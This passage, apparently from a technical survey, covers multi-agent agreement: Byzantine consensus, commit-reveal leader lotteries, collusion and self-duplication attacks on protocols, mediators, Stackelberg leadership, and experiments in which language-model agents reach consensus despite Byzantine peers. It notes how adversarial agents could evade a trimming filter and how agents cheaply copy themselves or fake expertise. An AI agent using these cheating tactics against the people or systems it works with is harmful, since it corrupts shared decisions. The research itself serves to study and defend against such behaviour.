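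Without signatures, the number of messages also rises steeply. Under the original algorithm, one sender needs 9 messages in a group of four that tolerates one Byzantine agent, 156 in a group of seven that tolerates two, and 3,609 in a group of ten that tolerates three. Later algorithms need far fewer. Timing is a more basic obstacle, because the algorithm requires agents to detect missing messages. If messages can take arbitrarily long, agents can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one, and no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus. Randomized protocols can still reach it with probability 1.

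### Choosing a leader by lottery

Many agents would want to influence an agreement without preventing it, as in the data-format game. Halpern and Vilaça study agents that most want their own option but would rather agree on another than not agree at all. Their fairness requirement is that if c of the n agents prefer an option and none of those c agents fails, the group must choose that option with a probability of at least c/n. When no agent fails, these minimum probabilities add up to 1, so each option's probability must equal its share of support. The simplest way to achieve this is to pick one agent at random and adopt its preference, with the others deferring to it for that decision only.

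The agents could instead take a majority vote. Between two formats, this gives no agent a reason to misstate its favourite, although the minority always loses. With three or more options that agents may rank in any order, an agent can sometimes get a better outcome by misstating its favourite. Halpern and Vilaça cite a theorem by Allan Gibbard showing that essentially the only rule that removes this incentive is to pick an agent at random and adopt its favourite.

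If the agents have no trusted party to draw lots, they must generate the randomness themselves. *Fair Leader Election for Rational Agents in Asynchronous Rings and Networks* (Yifrach and Mansour, 2018) describes a method in which each of n agents picks a random number from 1 to n and sends it to all the others. They add up the numbers and divide by n, and the remainder identifies the leader, with 0 standing for agent n. If four agents pick 3, 1, 4 and 2, the total is 10, the remainder is 2, and agent 2 leads. One honest agent is enough to make the draw fair, provided the others choose their numbers without knowing that agent's number.

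An agent can cheat by choosing last. Suppose agent 4 waits until it has seen 3, 1 and 4, which add up to 8. It then sends 4, bringing the total to 12, which leaves a remainder of 0 and elects agent 4. If messages can be delayed, the other agents cannot distinguish this trick from a slow connection.

The usual remedy is to have each agent first send a commitment, a scrambled version of its number that hides the number and prevents the agent from later revealing a different one. Once all the commitments have arrived, the agents reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments. Agent 4 can still wait to see the others' numbers before revealing its own, but it can no longer replace the 2 it picked.

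Agent 4 can still refuse to reveal its number, and whether honesty is an equilibrium depends on how the others respond. If they leave out its number but still allow it to win, it gets a second chance. The totals with and without its number are independent, so it can win with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, or about 44%, instead of 25%. If the others abandon the election instead, nobody leads. With payoffs of 2 for leading, 1 for following and 0 for failure, an honest agent expects 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.25. Refusing to reveal after an unfavourable draw would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.

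Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if every agent likes having any leader at least as much as having none, the commitments are secure, nobody reveals a number until all have committed, and a missing or false number ends the election. *Distributed Protocols for Leader Election* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) acknowledges that the threat to end the election may not be credible, because agents that carry it out also punish themselves, but shows that an additional, plausible assumption about payoffs makes it credible. The paper also points out a useless equilibrium in which nobody does anything, because one agent acting alone cannot elect a leader.

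If the election is run as a tournament, it does not have to be abandoned when an agent cheats. Agents meet in pairs, each pair tosses a coin by committing and revealing, and an agent that refuses to reveal loses its match. With 32 agents, five rounds produce a leader, and an honest agent wins with probability at least (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 however many of the others collude. According to *Game Theoretic Protocols inspired by Blockchains* (2021), even a majority coalition cannot raise its own chance of winning or lower an honest agent's. But the tournament requires a shared channel on which everyone can see who refused to reveal.

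### Coalitions, crashes and false identities

A protocol is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k agents gains by departing from it. Abraham and colleagues worked out how large k can be for leader election when every agent can message every other. In a group of 30, k can be as high as 29 if messages arrive in regular rounds. If messages can be delayed, the group must have more than 2k agents, so the largest possible k without cryptography is 14. Cryptographic commitments raise the limit back to 29, although colluders might then gain a very small amount.

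The limits also depend on who can talk to whom. Yifrach and Mansour studied a protocol for agents arranged in a ring, where each passes messages only to the next. They found that about 2∛n well-placed agents in a ring of n could dictate the result, or about 20 agents in a ring of 1,000. Earlier work had claimed that the protocol could resist any coalition smaller than half the group.

Agreement on an option is harder to protect from cheating than the choice of a leader. In *Consensus in Equilibrium*, Afek, Harel and colleagues (2019) asked whether one honest agent can hold out against a coalition of all the others. In their model, each agent receives an input of 0 or 1. The coalition may want an outcome that differs from its members' inputs, so they may lie about those inputs. The protocol is safe only if lying doesn't help the coalition, so the result must be a fair coin toss from the coalition's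 point of view, whatever inputs it reports.

This leaves only one possible rule, which is to choose 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 when it is even. Suppose the coalition reports only 0s. If the honest agent also has 0, validity requires the group to choose 0. If the honest agent has 1, the group must choose 1, since otherwise 0 would come up more than half the time. Now suppose the coalition reports a single 1. If the honest agent has 0, there is one 1 in total and the group chooses 1, so if the honest agent has 1, the group must choose 0. The same argument extends the rule to each higher number of 1s.

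If four agents all have 1, this rule violates validity by yielding 0, which nobody had. The same happens in every group with an even number of members, as *Impossibility of n-1-strong-equllibrium for Distributed Consensus with Rational Agents* (Jacob-Fanani and Harel, 2017) had already shown. With more than two options, no protocol works for a group of any size. An odd group choosing between two options can protect itself, but the rule can choose 0 even when 28 of 29 agents have 1. Protection against all but two agents is easier, and is possible for two options in groups of any size.

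A fair lottery does not solve the problem, because the colluders can all report the same input before the draw. *Rational Fair Consensus in the GOSSIP Model* (2017) also warns against assuming that a protocol for electing a leader fairly will produce fair consensus among self-interested agents. This matters more when the inputs are evidence, such as test results, because the colluders' false reports then corrupt the decision. If the inputs are only the agents' preferences, it seems reasonable that 29 agents out of 30 should usually get their way, and under the fairness rule above they do so 29 times in 30.

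Genuine failures give self-interested agents another opportunity to cheat. Halpern and Vilaça prove that if even one agent may crash, no fair protocol is an equilibrium under every possible pattern of crashes. Suppose only agent 1 prefers option 1, all the others prefer option 0, and agent 1 crashes. If it crashes before sending anything, the others must choose 0. If it crashes late enough, they choose 1 with some probability. Somewhere between these extremes, the arrival of one message first makes 1 possible, and the agent that receives it, which prefers 0, does better by pretending it never arrived.

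An agent may also gain by faking its own crash. Suppose agent 2 crashes after sending its preference to agent 1 alone. In a simple version of the lottery, agent 1 can keep agent 2 out of the draw by falling silent, which raises its own chance of winning from 1/n to 1/(n − 1). With thirty agents and payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, this raises its expected payoff by 1/29 − 1/30 = 1/870. But the protocol aborts if more than f agents seem to have crashed, which could lower agent 1's payoff by up to 2. Agent 1 therefore gains by faking a crash if the chance of a crash like agent 2's is more than 1,740 times the chance that f other agents really crash. That is possible if crashes are rare and f is large.

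The full protocol selects at random only from agents that have not failed, and it hides the random numbers until the last round. It is an equilibrium when the distribution of crashes is known, does not single out particular agents, and rarely cuts off information from those still working. It can handle up to n − 2 crashes.

These protocols also assume that everyone knows how many agents there are. An agent that poses as two has two chances in the lottery. Afek, Rafaeli and Sulamy (2017), in *Cheating by Duplication*, calculated how precisely agents must know the size of the group to prevent this. In a leader election, the agents' upper bound on the group's size can exceed their lower bound by at most one.

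Suppose the group is equally likely to have four or five members, and an agent cares only about winning. If it is honest, it wins with probability ½(1/4 + 1/5) = 22.5%. If it poses as two agents, it wins 2/5 of the time in a group of four, but in a group of five the others count six members and abort. Its overall chance is ½ × 2/5 = 20%, so it does better to be honest. If the group were equally likely to have four, five or six members, an honest agent would win about 20.6% of the time, and one posing as two would win with probability ⅓(2/5 + 2/6), or about 24.4%.

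*The Role of A-priori Information in Networks of Rational Agents* (2019) shows that agents must know the network's exact size if their beliefs about it follow a geometric distribution, in which each larger size is less likely than the one before. This is a practical concern for AI agents because starting another copy of a program usually takes few resources.

### Replacing a trusted mediator by conversation

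A trusted party, called a mediator, could solve most of these problems by collecting the agents' preferences in private and announcing the result. The mediator here only gathers information and sends instructions, and does not act on the agents' behalf. Under some conditions, the agents can reproduce its work by talking among themselves.

Agents can compute with information that no single agent holds in full. Suppose three agents want to count the votes for A without revealing who cast them. A vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0. Each agent splits its vote into three random-looking digits whose sum ends in that 1 or 0, keeps one digit, and sends one to each of the other two agents.

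| | Held by agent 1 | Held by agent 2 | Held by agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From agent 1, which votes A | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| From agent 2, which votes B | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| From agent 3, which votes A | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Last digit of the total | 3 | 0 | 9 |

Each agent publishes only the last digit of its own column's total. These digits add up to 12, and the last digit of that sum, 2, is the number of votes for A. This simple version fails if an agent publishes a false digit. Larger groups can distribute the pieces so that honest agents can detect and correct false ones, but without cryptography this works only if honest agents outnumber cheating ones.

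The theorems distinguish self-interested agents, which may form coalitions of up to k members, from up to t faulty agents, which may act against their own interests. An equilibrium is (k, t)-robust if no coalition of k agents can gain by departing from it and no t agents can make the others worse off. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) gives the group-size thresholds for messages that arrive in regular rounds. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) extends them to messages that can be delayed. The last column below gives the smallest sufficient group when k = 2 and t = 1.

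| Size needed | Messages | Further requirements | Result | Smallest group if k = 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Regular rounds | None | Exact | 10 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Regular rounds | Known payoffs and a punishment | Exact | 8 |
| n > 2k + 2t | Regular rounds | A broadcast channel | Approximate | 7 |
| n > k + 3t | Regular rounds | Cryptography | Approximate | 6 |
| n > k + t | Regular rounds | Cryptography and a trusted registry of keys | Approximate | 4 |
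| n > 4k + 4t | Delayed | None | Exact | 13 |
| n > 3k + 3t | Delayed | None | Approximate | 10 |

All these results assume private channels that outsiders cannot intercept. In an approximate result, an agent may still gain a very small amount by cheating. A punishment is a strategy that leaves every agent worse off than the agreed outcome, even if up to k + t agents refuse to take part. When agents can threaten a punishment, fewer of them need to be honest to deter the others from cheating.

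With no self-interested coalition (k = 0), the first threshold becomes n > 3t, which is the bound for Byzantine agreement. The key registry serves the same purpose as signatures did in Byzantine agreement, letting agents prove who sent what. Below each threshold, conversation cannot replace the mediator in at least one game, though it may still do so in others. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves this for the 4k + 4t threshold. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) shows that, with no faulty agents, groups larger than 3k, or 4k with delays, are sufficient even if every threat must be credible.

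Agents can therefore reach one binding outcome without a single decision-maker. Thirty agents could hold a lottery or count votes among themselves, and each would act on the result because it could not gain by doing otherwise. With regular rounds and no further requirements, this would work even if up to nine of them were colluding or faulty.

However, conversation can reproduce only outcomes that would already be stable with a mediator. It gives the group no power over an agent that would gain by ignoring the mediator's instructions. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that agents must trust the communication channels and, in some cases, the registry of keys instead of the mediator. They argue that agents may find these easier to trust.

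### How well language-model agents reach agreement

The theorems describe what agents can achieve by running the right protocol. In experiments, researchers have asked language models to reach agreement by discussion. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw all the other proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid if all the honest agents held the same number and it was one of their starting numbers.

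In 600 runs without any Byzantine agents, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. Most of the failures were timeouts, and agents rarely settled on an invalid number. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. All the agents would agree after one exchange if each adopted the lowest starting number, but nobody had given them such a rule and they often failed to find one.

The agents were Qwen3 open-weight models. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 15.8% of runs and the 14-billion-parameter model in 67.4%. Warning the larger model about possible Byzantine agents lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were present.

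Adding Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones made agreement even rarer, again mostly by stalling it. The Byzantine agents had to send everyone the same message, which ruled out the conflicting messages that defeat a group of three.

Classical methods can repair some of these failures. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested a similar game with 15 honest agents, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. By the 3B + 1 rule, such a group should tolerate seven Byzantine agents, but the honest agents never agreed in tests with six, even when they had 30 rounds. Filtering out the B lowest and B highest proposals before each agent saw the list raised agreement to about 100%.

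The filter also worked when the researchers overestimated the number of Byzantine agents. With none present, a filter that removed six values from each end raised agreement from 60% to 100% in ten trials. This suggests the filter helps partly by narrowing the range of numbers the agents choose from.

However, the test was easy for the filter because the Byzantine agents did not know about it and were instructed to push towards the extremes, which are the values it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary proposing more moderate numbers could evade it. The filter also added little in a network where each agent could reach only some of the others, because the agents there already agreed in most runs.

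Sorting and trimming works for numbers but not for written answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the idea to text by having each agent judge for itself the reliability of the messages it receives, filter them, and refine its own answer over several rounds. Agents don't rely on the confidence that senders report, because a Byzantine agent can fake it. In the paper's experiments, honest agents maintained their performance across a range of networks where earlier methods collapsed.

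The failures in the two number games may not carry over to stronger models. The models tested had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the larger Qwen3 model succeeded more than four times as often as the smaller one. Some of the difficulty may lie in reading a list of proposals, which Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 did without mistakes in the majority-following experiments. Developers can also have ordinary software exchange the messages, check the signatures and count the votes, so that each model supplies only its preference and doesn't have to invent a protocol in conversation.

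## Following an agent that moves first

In the data-format game, agent 1 can decide the format by moving first. Suppose it writes its files in format A, cannot rewrite them, and lets agent 2 see them. Agent 2 then gets 1 from using A and 0 from using B, so it uses A, and agent 1 gets 2. Agent 2 would have preferred to move first and choose B, but both agents do better than the 2/3 that each expects from the mixed equilibrium.

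The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published this model of leadership in 1934. One agent, the leader, makes a commitment x, which is an advance choice that it cannot take back and that others can see. The follower then chooses its best reply, r(x). The leader picks the x that maximises its own utility, u₁(x, r(x)), and the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The follower defers only because doing so serves its own interest, so the leader can never get it to choose anything but its best reply.

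### What a commitment adds

In the data-format game, a message that agent 2 believes works as well as a commitment. In other games the leader must be unable to change its mind. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, give an example with these payoffs, agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays right |
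|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays up** | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays down** | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If both agents choose at once, agent 1 plays down, which gives it a higher payoff whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 therefore plays right, and each gets 20. If agent 1 can commit to up, agent 2 replies with left and each gets 40. The commitment has to be binding, because once agent 2 has played left, agent 1 could get 80 by switching to down.

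If agent 2 leads, each agent gets 20 again, because committing to left would lead agent 1 to play down and leave agent 2 with 0, so agent 2 plays right. Both agents therefore want agent 1 to lead. Liu and colleagues argue that the order of moves usually matters in longer sequences too, where each agent follows those before it and leads those after it. With n agents, each order imposes n conditions on the n strategies. An outcome that is an equilibrium under two orders has to satisfy 2n conditions with only n unknowns, which is rarely possible.

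A leader can also gain at the follower's expense by committing to a lottery. Suppose agent 1 commits to playing down with probability p, and agent 2 knows p but not the result of the draw. Agent 2 then gets an average of 40(1 − p) from left and 20p from right, so it prefers left as long as p is below 2/3. With p just under 2/3, agent 1 gets an average of nearly 67 and agent 2 about 13, less than the 20 agent 2 would get without a leader.

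At exactly 2/3, agent 2 is indifferent, so we need a rule for breaking ties. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower picks the reply that is best for the leader. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues, 2024) uses the more cautious assumption that the follower picks the reply that is worst for the leader.

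A natural way for a machine-learning system to commit is to freeze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But a frozen language model still responds differently to different inputs, so other agents also need to know what it will do in the current situation.

Committing first may also fail to settle the decision when there are several followers. Suppose thirty agents each earn 1 for every partner that shares their format. One commits to A, and the other 29 then choose simultaneously. All 29 choosing A is stable, but so is all 29 choosing B, because a follower that switched to A alone would earn 1 instead of 28. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, treat the followers' reply as a Nash equilibrium among themselves, so the followers still face the problem of equilibrium selection.

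The difficulty disappears if the agents choose one at a time and each sees all the earlier choices. If the first 29 agree, the thirtieth does best to match them. The twenty-ninth agent can foresee this, so it also matches. The same reasoning applies back to the second agent, so the first agent decides for all thirty.

### Which agent leads when both want to

Having a leader isn't always good for the follower. Loftin and colleagues give the example of two firms that choose how much to produce, with a price that falls as total output rises. If firm 1 produces x and firm 2 produces y, firm 1 earns x(49 − x − y) and firm 2 earns y(49 − x − y). When they choose at the same time, each produces about 16.3 and earns about 267. If firm 1 moves first, it produces 24.5, firm 2 cuts its output to 12.25, and they earn about 300 and 150. If both commit to the leader's output of 24.5, the price only covers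 their costs and neither makes a profit.

Van Damme and Hurkens call this last outcome a Stackelberg war in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (1996). To study which firm will risk it, they use a game that Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky introduced in 1990. Each player either commits to an action in period 1 or waits until period 2, when it can see whether the other committed and to what. If both wait, they choose simultaneously.

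In the data-format example, each agent can commit only to its own favourite format. If both agents wait, they play the mixed equilibrium. The game has the following payoffs.

| | Agent 2 commits to B | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 commits to A** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 1, 2 | 2/3, 2/3 |

Either agent leading is a stable outcome, and the payoffs don't favour one over the other, so the agents now have to coordinate on who leads instead of on a format. In the mixed equilibrium, each commits with probability 4/7. About a third of the time, both commit to different formats and get 0. Each agent's expected payoff is 6/7, or about 0.86, which is more than 2/3 but less than even a follower gets.

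A difference between the agents can settle which one leads. In the table, each agent should commit only if it believes the other will wait with a probability above 3/7, or 43%. Now suppose agent 1 can convert files with some loss of payoff, so it still gets 0.5 from a failed exchange. This also raises its payoff when both wait to 0.875. Agent 1 now gains from committing if agent 2 waits with a probability above 31%, while agent 2's threshold is still 43%. In a game with two options for each agent, the risk-dominant outcome is the one whose leader needs less confidence, which here is agent 1.

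Van Damme and Hurkens find that the more efficient of two firms leads for this reason. Suppose the price when nobody produces would be 12 above the efficient firm's unit cost and 10 above the other's. Their formulas then give these profits:

| | Efficient firm | Less efficient firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leads | 24.5 | 8 |
| Both choose at once | 21.8 | 7.1 |
| Follows | 16 | 2.25 |
| Both commit as leaders | 7 | −4 |

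The efficient firm should commit if the probability that its rival waits is above 77%. For the other firm, the threshold is 88%. Both thresholds are high because each firm loses much more in a war than it gains by leading. Van Damme and Hurkens warn that comparing only two options per player gives the wrong answer in some games, but they reach the same result for this market when firms can commit to any quantity.

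The leader does not always have the better position. In *Endogenous Price Leadership* (2001), van Damme and Hurkens study firms that set prices instead of quantities. Each firm would rather follow, but the low-cost firm still leads because waiting is riskier for it.

People do not follow these predictions closely. In experiments with the commitment game, leader–follower outcomes were extremely rare, partly because followers learned to punish leaders that exploited them. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) offers another explanation, a model in which leader–follower equilibria do not exist if players think only a realistic number of steps ahead. Language-model agents may reason further ahead than the people in these experiments did, but the theory also requires each agent to expect the other to reason that far.

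In a second game from Hamilton and Slutsky, players announce when they will move before deciding what to do. This suits the data-format example. If agent 1 announces that it will go first, agent 2 waits, because it gets 1 by going second and only 2/3 by also going first. In the example of the two firms, theory predicts that both move early, because a follower earns 150 instead of 267. But Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, found that a substantial proportion of people chose the later period.

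Agents that learn by trial and error may never settle which of them leads. Loftin and colleagues let two learners negotiate their roles by trying each for a while and favouring the one with the higher payoff, but could not guarantee that the roles would ever become fixed. In their method, the leader holds its strategy fixed while the follower adapts, then adjusts it based on the follower's response. The leader doesn't need to know the follower's payoffs, but it must give the follower time to adapt. If the follower closes a tenth of the gap to its best reply each round, the leader must wait about 22 rounds to see 90% of the response. Fiez and colleagues likewise have the leader learn more slowly than the follower.

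### Following an agent that seems to know more

An agent may also follow the first mover because it believes the first mover is better informed. Suppose one agent's tests for a software fault are right 90% of the time and everyone else's 70% of the time. If another agent's test contradicts the better one, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the better test is right with probability

(0.9 × 0.3)/(0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27/0.34 ≈ 79%.

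The agent should therefore follow the leader, but it would have no reason to follow one whose tests were no better than its own.

In economic models of timing, the better-informed side also tends to move first. Van Damme and Hurkens describe a model by George Mailath in which only the firm that knows the state of demand can move early. That firm moves early even when it would earn more on average by choosing at the same time as its rival.

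An agent that benefits from being followed has a reason to appear well informed, whether or not it is. Suppose leading has a payoff of 2 and following has a payoff of 1, so an agent gains 1 by being believed. If claiming expertise takes no effort, every agent will claim it and the others will learn nothing from the claim. Now suppose the effort of publishing a worked solution lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 if it knows the subject and by 1.5 if it does not. An expert then gains 0.5 overall by publishing and a non-expert loses 0.5, so the others can trust a published solution as a sign of expertise. Confident prose from a language model is a poor signal because the model can produce it with almost no effort, while a record of past predictions is harder to fake.

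*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) showed such a record to groups of language-model agents that drew on a shared canvas. Each agent controlled a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, and nobody told them what to draw. When Auber scored their predictions of the canvas and showed all the agents the ranking, they began to imitate the best predictors. This imitation made the canvas easier for the best predictors to predict, which helped them stay ahead. Their lead lasted until a new pattern took hold elsewhere and other agents became the best predictors.

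A leader's predictions come true partly because others copy it, so its record can make it look better informed than it is. Auber presents the results as preliminary. The sessions lasted about an hour with 9 to 25 agents, and the rules encouraged agents to pay attention to good predictors. But even in an earlier version without a ranking, agents imitated some of their peers more than others.

### Changing the leader from one decision to the next

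The leader can change over time. Liu and colleagues trained one program to choose the order in which agents move, based on the current situation, while the agents learned to act in that order. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tested on simulated robot-control tasks. This approach suits a system with one designer, but self-interested agents would also care how often each gets to lead.

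*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) addresses this problem with a game that has the same payoffs as the data-format example. Over four rounds, a permanent leader gets 8 and its follower gets 4, while two agents that take turns leading get 6 each. Taking turns therefore gives each agent an average of 1.5 per round, the same as the shared coin toss.

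Taking turns as leader may not sustain cooperation if a leader can exploit its turn. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader's choice determines the follower's. If the leader cooperates, it gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If it defects, it gets 3 and the follower gets −2. Two agents that alternate average 1.5 each per round if they always cooperate and 0.5 if they always defect. But the leader in the last round gains by defecting, since nobody can respond afterwards. The leader in the round before therefore has nothing to gain by cooperating either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so leaders defect from the start.

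Dodwadmath and Maghsudi added a separate learning program that only selects the leader. It tracks past payoffs, so an agent that leads fairly can earn more turns as leader. It can also transfer payoffs between agents at the end, a threat meant to prevent defection in the last round. In tests with two and four agents, the worst-off agent did better under this system than under a permanent leader, fixed turns or a vote. Selfish agents often failed to agree when they voted on who should lead. The agents were simple learning programs whose responses as followers were automatic, so the experiment does not show that language models would behave the same way.

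### How often leaders arise unprompted

In most of these experiments, the designers built in a leader role. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave teams of language-model agents no roles. Each agent worked on the same problem in its own copy of the environment, usually for 12 hours, and could read and write posts on a shared forum. The researchers examined 707 runs by teams of 2 to 32 agents, all using the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B.

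Of these runs, 149 contained eight or more instructions to named teammates. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout the run in only five of them. Typically, the most directive agent gave about a third of the instructions. Agents also did not defer to whoever was ahead. On the two tasks where Wang and colleagues measured this, the agent with the leading score received 17.5% of the agreements directed at teammates and the same share of the rejections.

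All five runs with a lasting leader involved small teams searching for the source of a simulated groundwater contamination. Each answer was nine numbers, and each agent could submit one every two minutes. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, agent 4 in a team of five found a promising region, and eight minutes later agent 2 began dividing up the search. Agent 2 gave 31 of the run's 56 instructions to named teammates and coordinated the team for about five hours. When two teammates disagreed about a direction, it announced what each result of a single test would mean and then ran the test.

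The other agents did follow agent 2, according to the submission records. After agent 2 told agent 4 to hold, agent 4 went from 9.1 submissions per 20 minutes to 4.0 and spent about 50 minutes mostly waiting. The team's best score rose from 60.3 to 67.9 while agent 2 was in charge and later reached 73.05, the fourth-highest score among ten runs by teams of five. One run is not enough to tell whether the leader helped, though teams did worse on three tasks when the researchers appointed a manager.

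Other studies also found little lasting hierarchy. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), self-organised groups formed at most two layers of management, even with 64 agents, and the agents invented new roles for each task instead of keeping fixed ones. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified leaders by how many messages each agent received and found that having a leader did not consistently help. By contrast, in *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) describes one agent that came to assign work to hundreds of others without being given that role, although the arrangement was temporary and fragile.

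Judging by the models, leaders may have been so rare in the forum teams because the agents had little need for a single decision. A team's score was the best result that any member submitted, so two agents could pursue different ideas without getting the 0 they would get in the data-format game. The agents had more reason to coordinate in the contamination task, because they could easily divide the search and would risk wasting submissions on the same numbers if they didn't. But at least one other task had the same two-minute limit and produced no lasting leader, so scarce submissions alone do not explain why a leader emerges.

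The agents were also copies of one model with the same instructions. When agents have equal stakes and information, risk dominance does not favour any of them as leader, so which one leads has to depend on an accident of timing. Agent 2 may have become the leader simply because it was the first to post a plan after the discovery.

In 86% of teams on the contamination task, agents tried to avoid duplication in a different way, by regularly posting a claim before trying a set of numbers. This was unreliable. In the two runs where Wang and colleagues could match claims to submissions, a third of the claims named numbers that a teammate had already tried. Even so, a claim works like a small commitment, because it is public and the other agents do best to search elsewhere. Counting instructions would not capture this kind of leadership, which may have been common in these teams but lasted only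 a few minutes before another agent posted first.

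## Handing the decision to a mediator

Moving first does not help in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3. An agent that commits first to cooperating gets 0, because the other still does best to defect.

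Each agent would gain if it could cooperate only if the other does too. A mediator makes this possible by playing on behalf of the agents that choose to delegate to it, using a rule that everyone knows beforehand. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed this model in the 2000s.

### Adding the option to delegate

In a mediated game, each agent can choose its own action, as in the original game, or delegate the choice to a mediator. The mediator follows a rule that specifies, for every possible set of delegating agents, how it will act for each of them. The mediator has no power over agents that don't delegate.

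Suppose the mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The payoffs are then as follows, with agent 1's first.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

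If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 5 from delegating or defecting and 3 from cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 from delegating or defecting and 0 from cooperating. If agent 2 delegates, agent 1 gets 3 from delegating, 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating. Agent 1 therefore never does worse by delegating than by choosing its own action. The same holds for agent 2, so it is an equilibrium for both to delegate. The mediator then decides for both agents, though neither was forced to delegate.

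Both agents defecting is also an equilibrium, because an agent that delegates alone still gets 1. With two agents, this equilibrium is fragile. If agent 1 thinks that agent 2 will delegate with probability q and otherwise defect, delegating raises agent 1's expected payoff by 2q, so even a small chance makes delegating worthwhile.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same construction works in any game that has a Nash equilibrium s and another outcome a that every agent prefers to s. If all the agents delegate, the mediator plays a for them. If only some delegate, it plays their parts of s. When a single agent refuses, the others therefore play their parts of s, and by the definition of Nash equilibrium the agent that refused can get at most its payoff in s, which is less than its payoff in a.

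The proof does not rule out worse equilibria, and a large group can more easily get stuck in one. Under this rule, an agent in a group of thirty gains from delegating only if the other twenty-nine all delegate. If each of them independently delegates with 95% probability, the chance that all of them do is only about 23%.

### Resisting agents that leave together

An arrangement that no single agent wants to leave may still fail if several agents leave together. *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz, 2008) therefore applies a stricter test, strong equilibrium, which requires that no group of agents can make every member better off by changing their strategies together. A strong mediated equilibrium is a strong equilibrium of the mediated game.

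In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, delegation by both agents passes the test, because neither gains by withdrawing on its own and no outcome gives both more than 3. Mutual defection fails the test, because both agents would gain if they switched to delegating together.

Larger groups are harder to hold together. Suppose a job needs exactly two agents that choose each other. Each partner gets 2, and an agent without a partner gets 0. With three agents, a mediator that treats them alike can pair only two at a time, so each gets 4/3 on average. Any two of them could get 2 each by leaving the mediator and always working together. With four agents, the mediator can form two pairs, so everyone gets 2 and no group has a reason to leave.

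Tennenholtz gives a general condition of this kind for symmetric games, which look the same to every agent. A mediator can achieve the highest total payoff and resist coalitions of up to k agents whenever the number of agents is divisible by k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k). With thirty agents, this guarantees resistance to coalitions of up to three, because 30 is divisible by 3! = 6. It doesn't guarantee resistance to coalitions of four, because 30 is not divisible by 4! = 24, although a mediator can still resist them in some games. A mediator can resist coalitions of every size in a symmetric game if some division of the total payoff gives each coalition at least what it could secure for itself.

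What a mediator can achieve also depends on what it knows. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2007) compare mediators with different information and find a natural class of them that can produce fair and efficient outcomes from which no coalition can profitably deviate.

### How harshly to treat agents that refuse

The mediator's rule must also cover what happens when some agents refuse to delegate. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) compares two answers. One is a punishing mediator, which maximises the total payoff if everyone delegates, and otherwise uses the delegating agents to make the others as badly off as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this doesn't hurt a lone delegator, since it would have defected anyway. In other games, punishment also hurts the delegating agents. For example, if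 one of thirty diners refuses to delegate and tries to book a table at a restaurant that has three, a punishing mediator sends the other twenty-nine there too, and each diner has a one in ten chance of getting a table.

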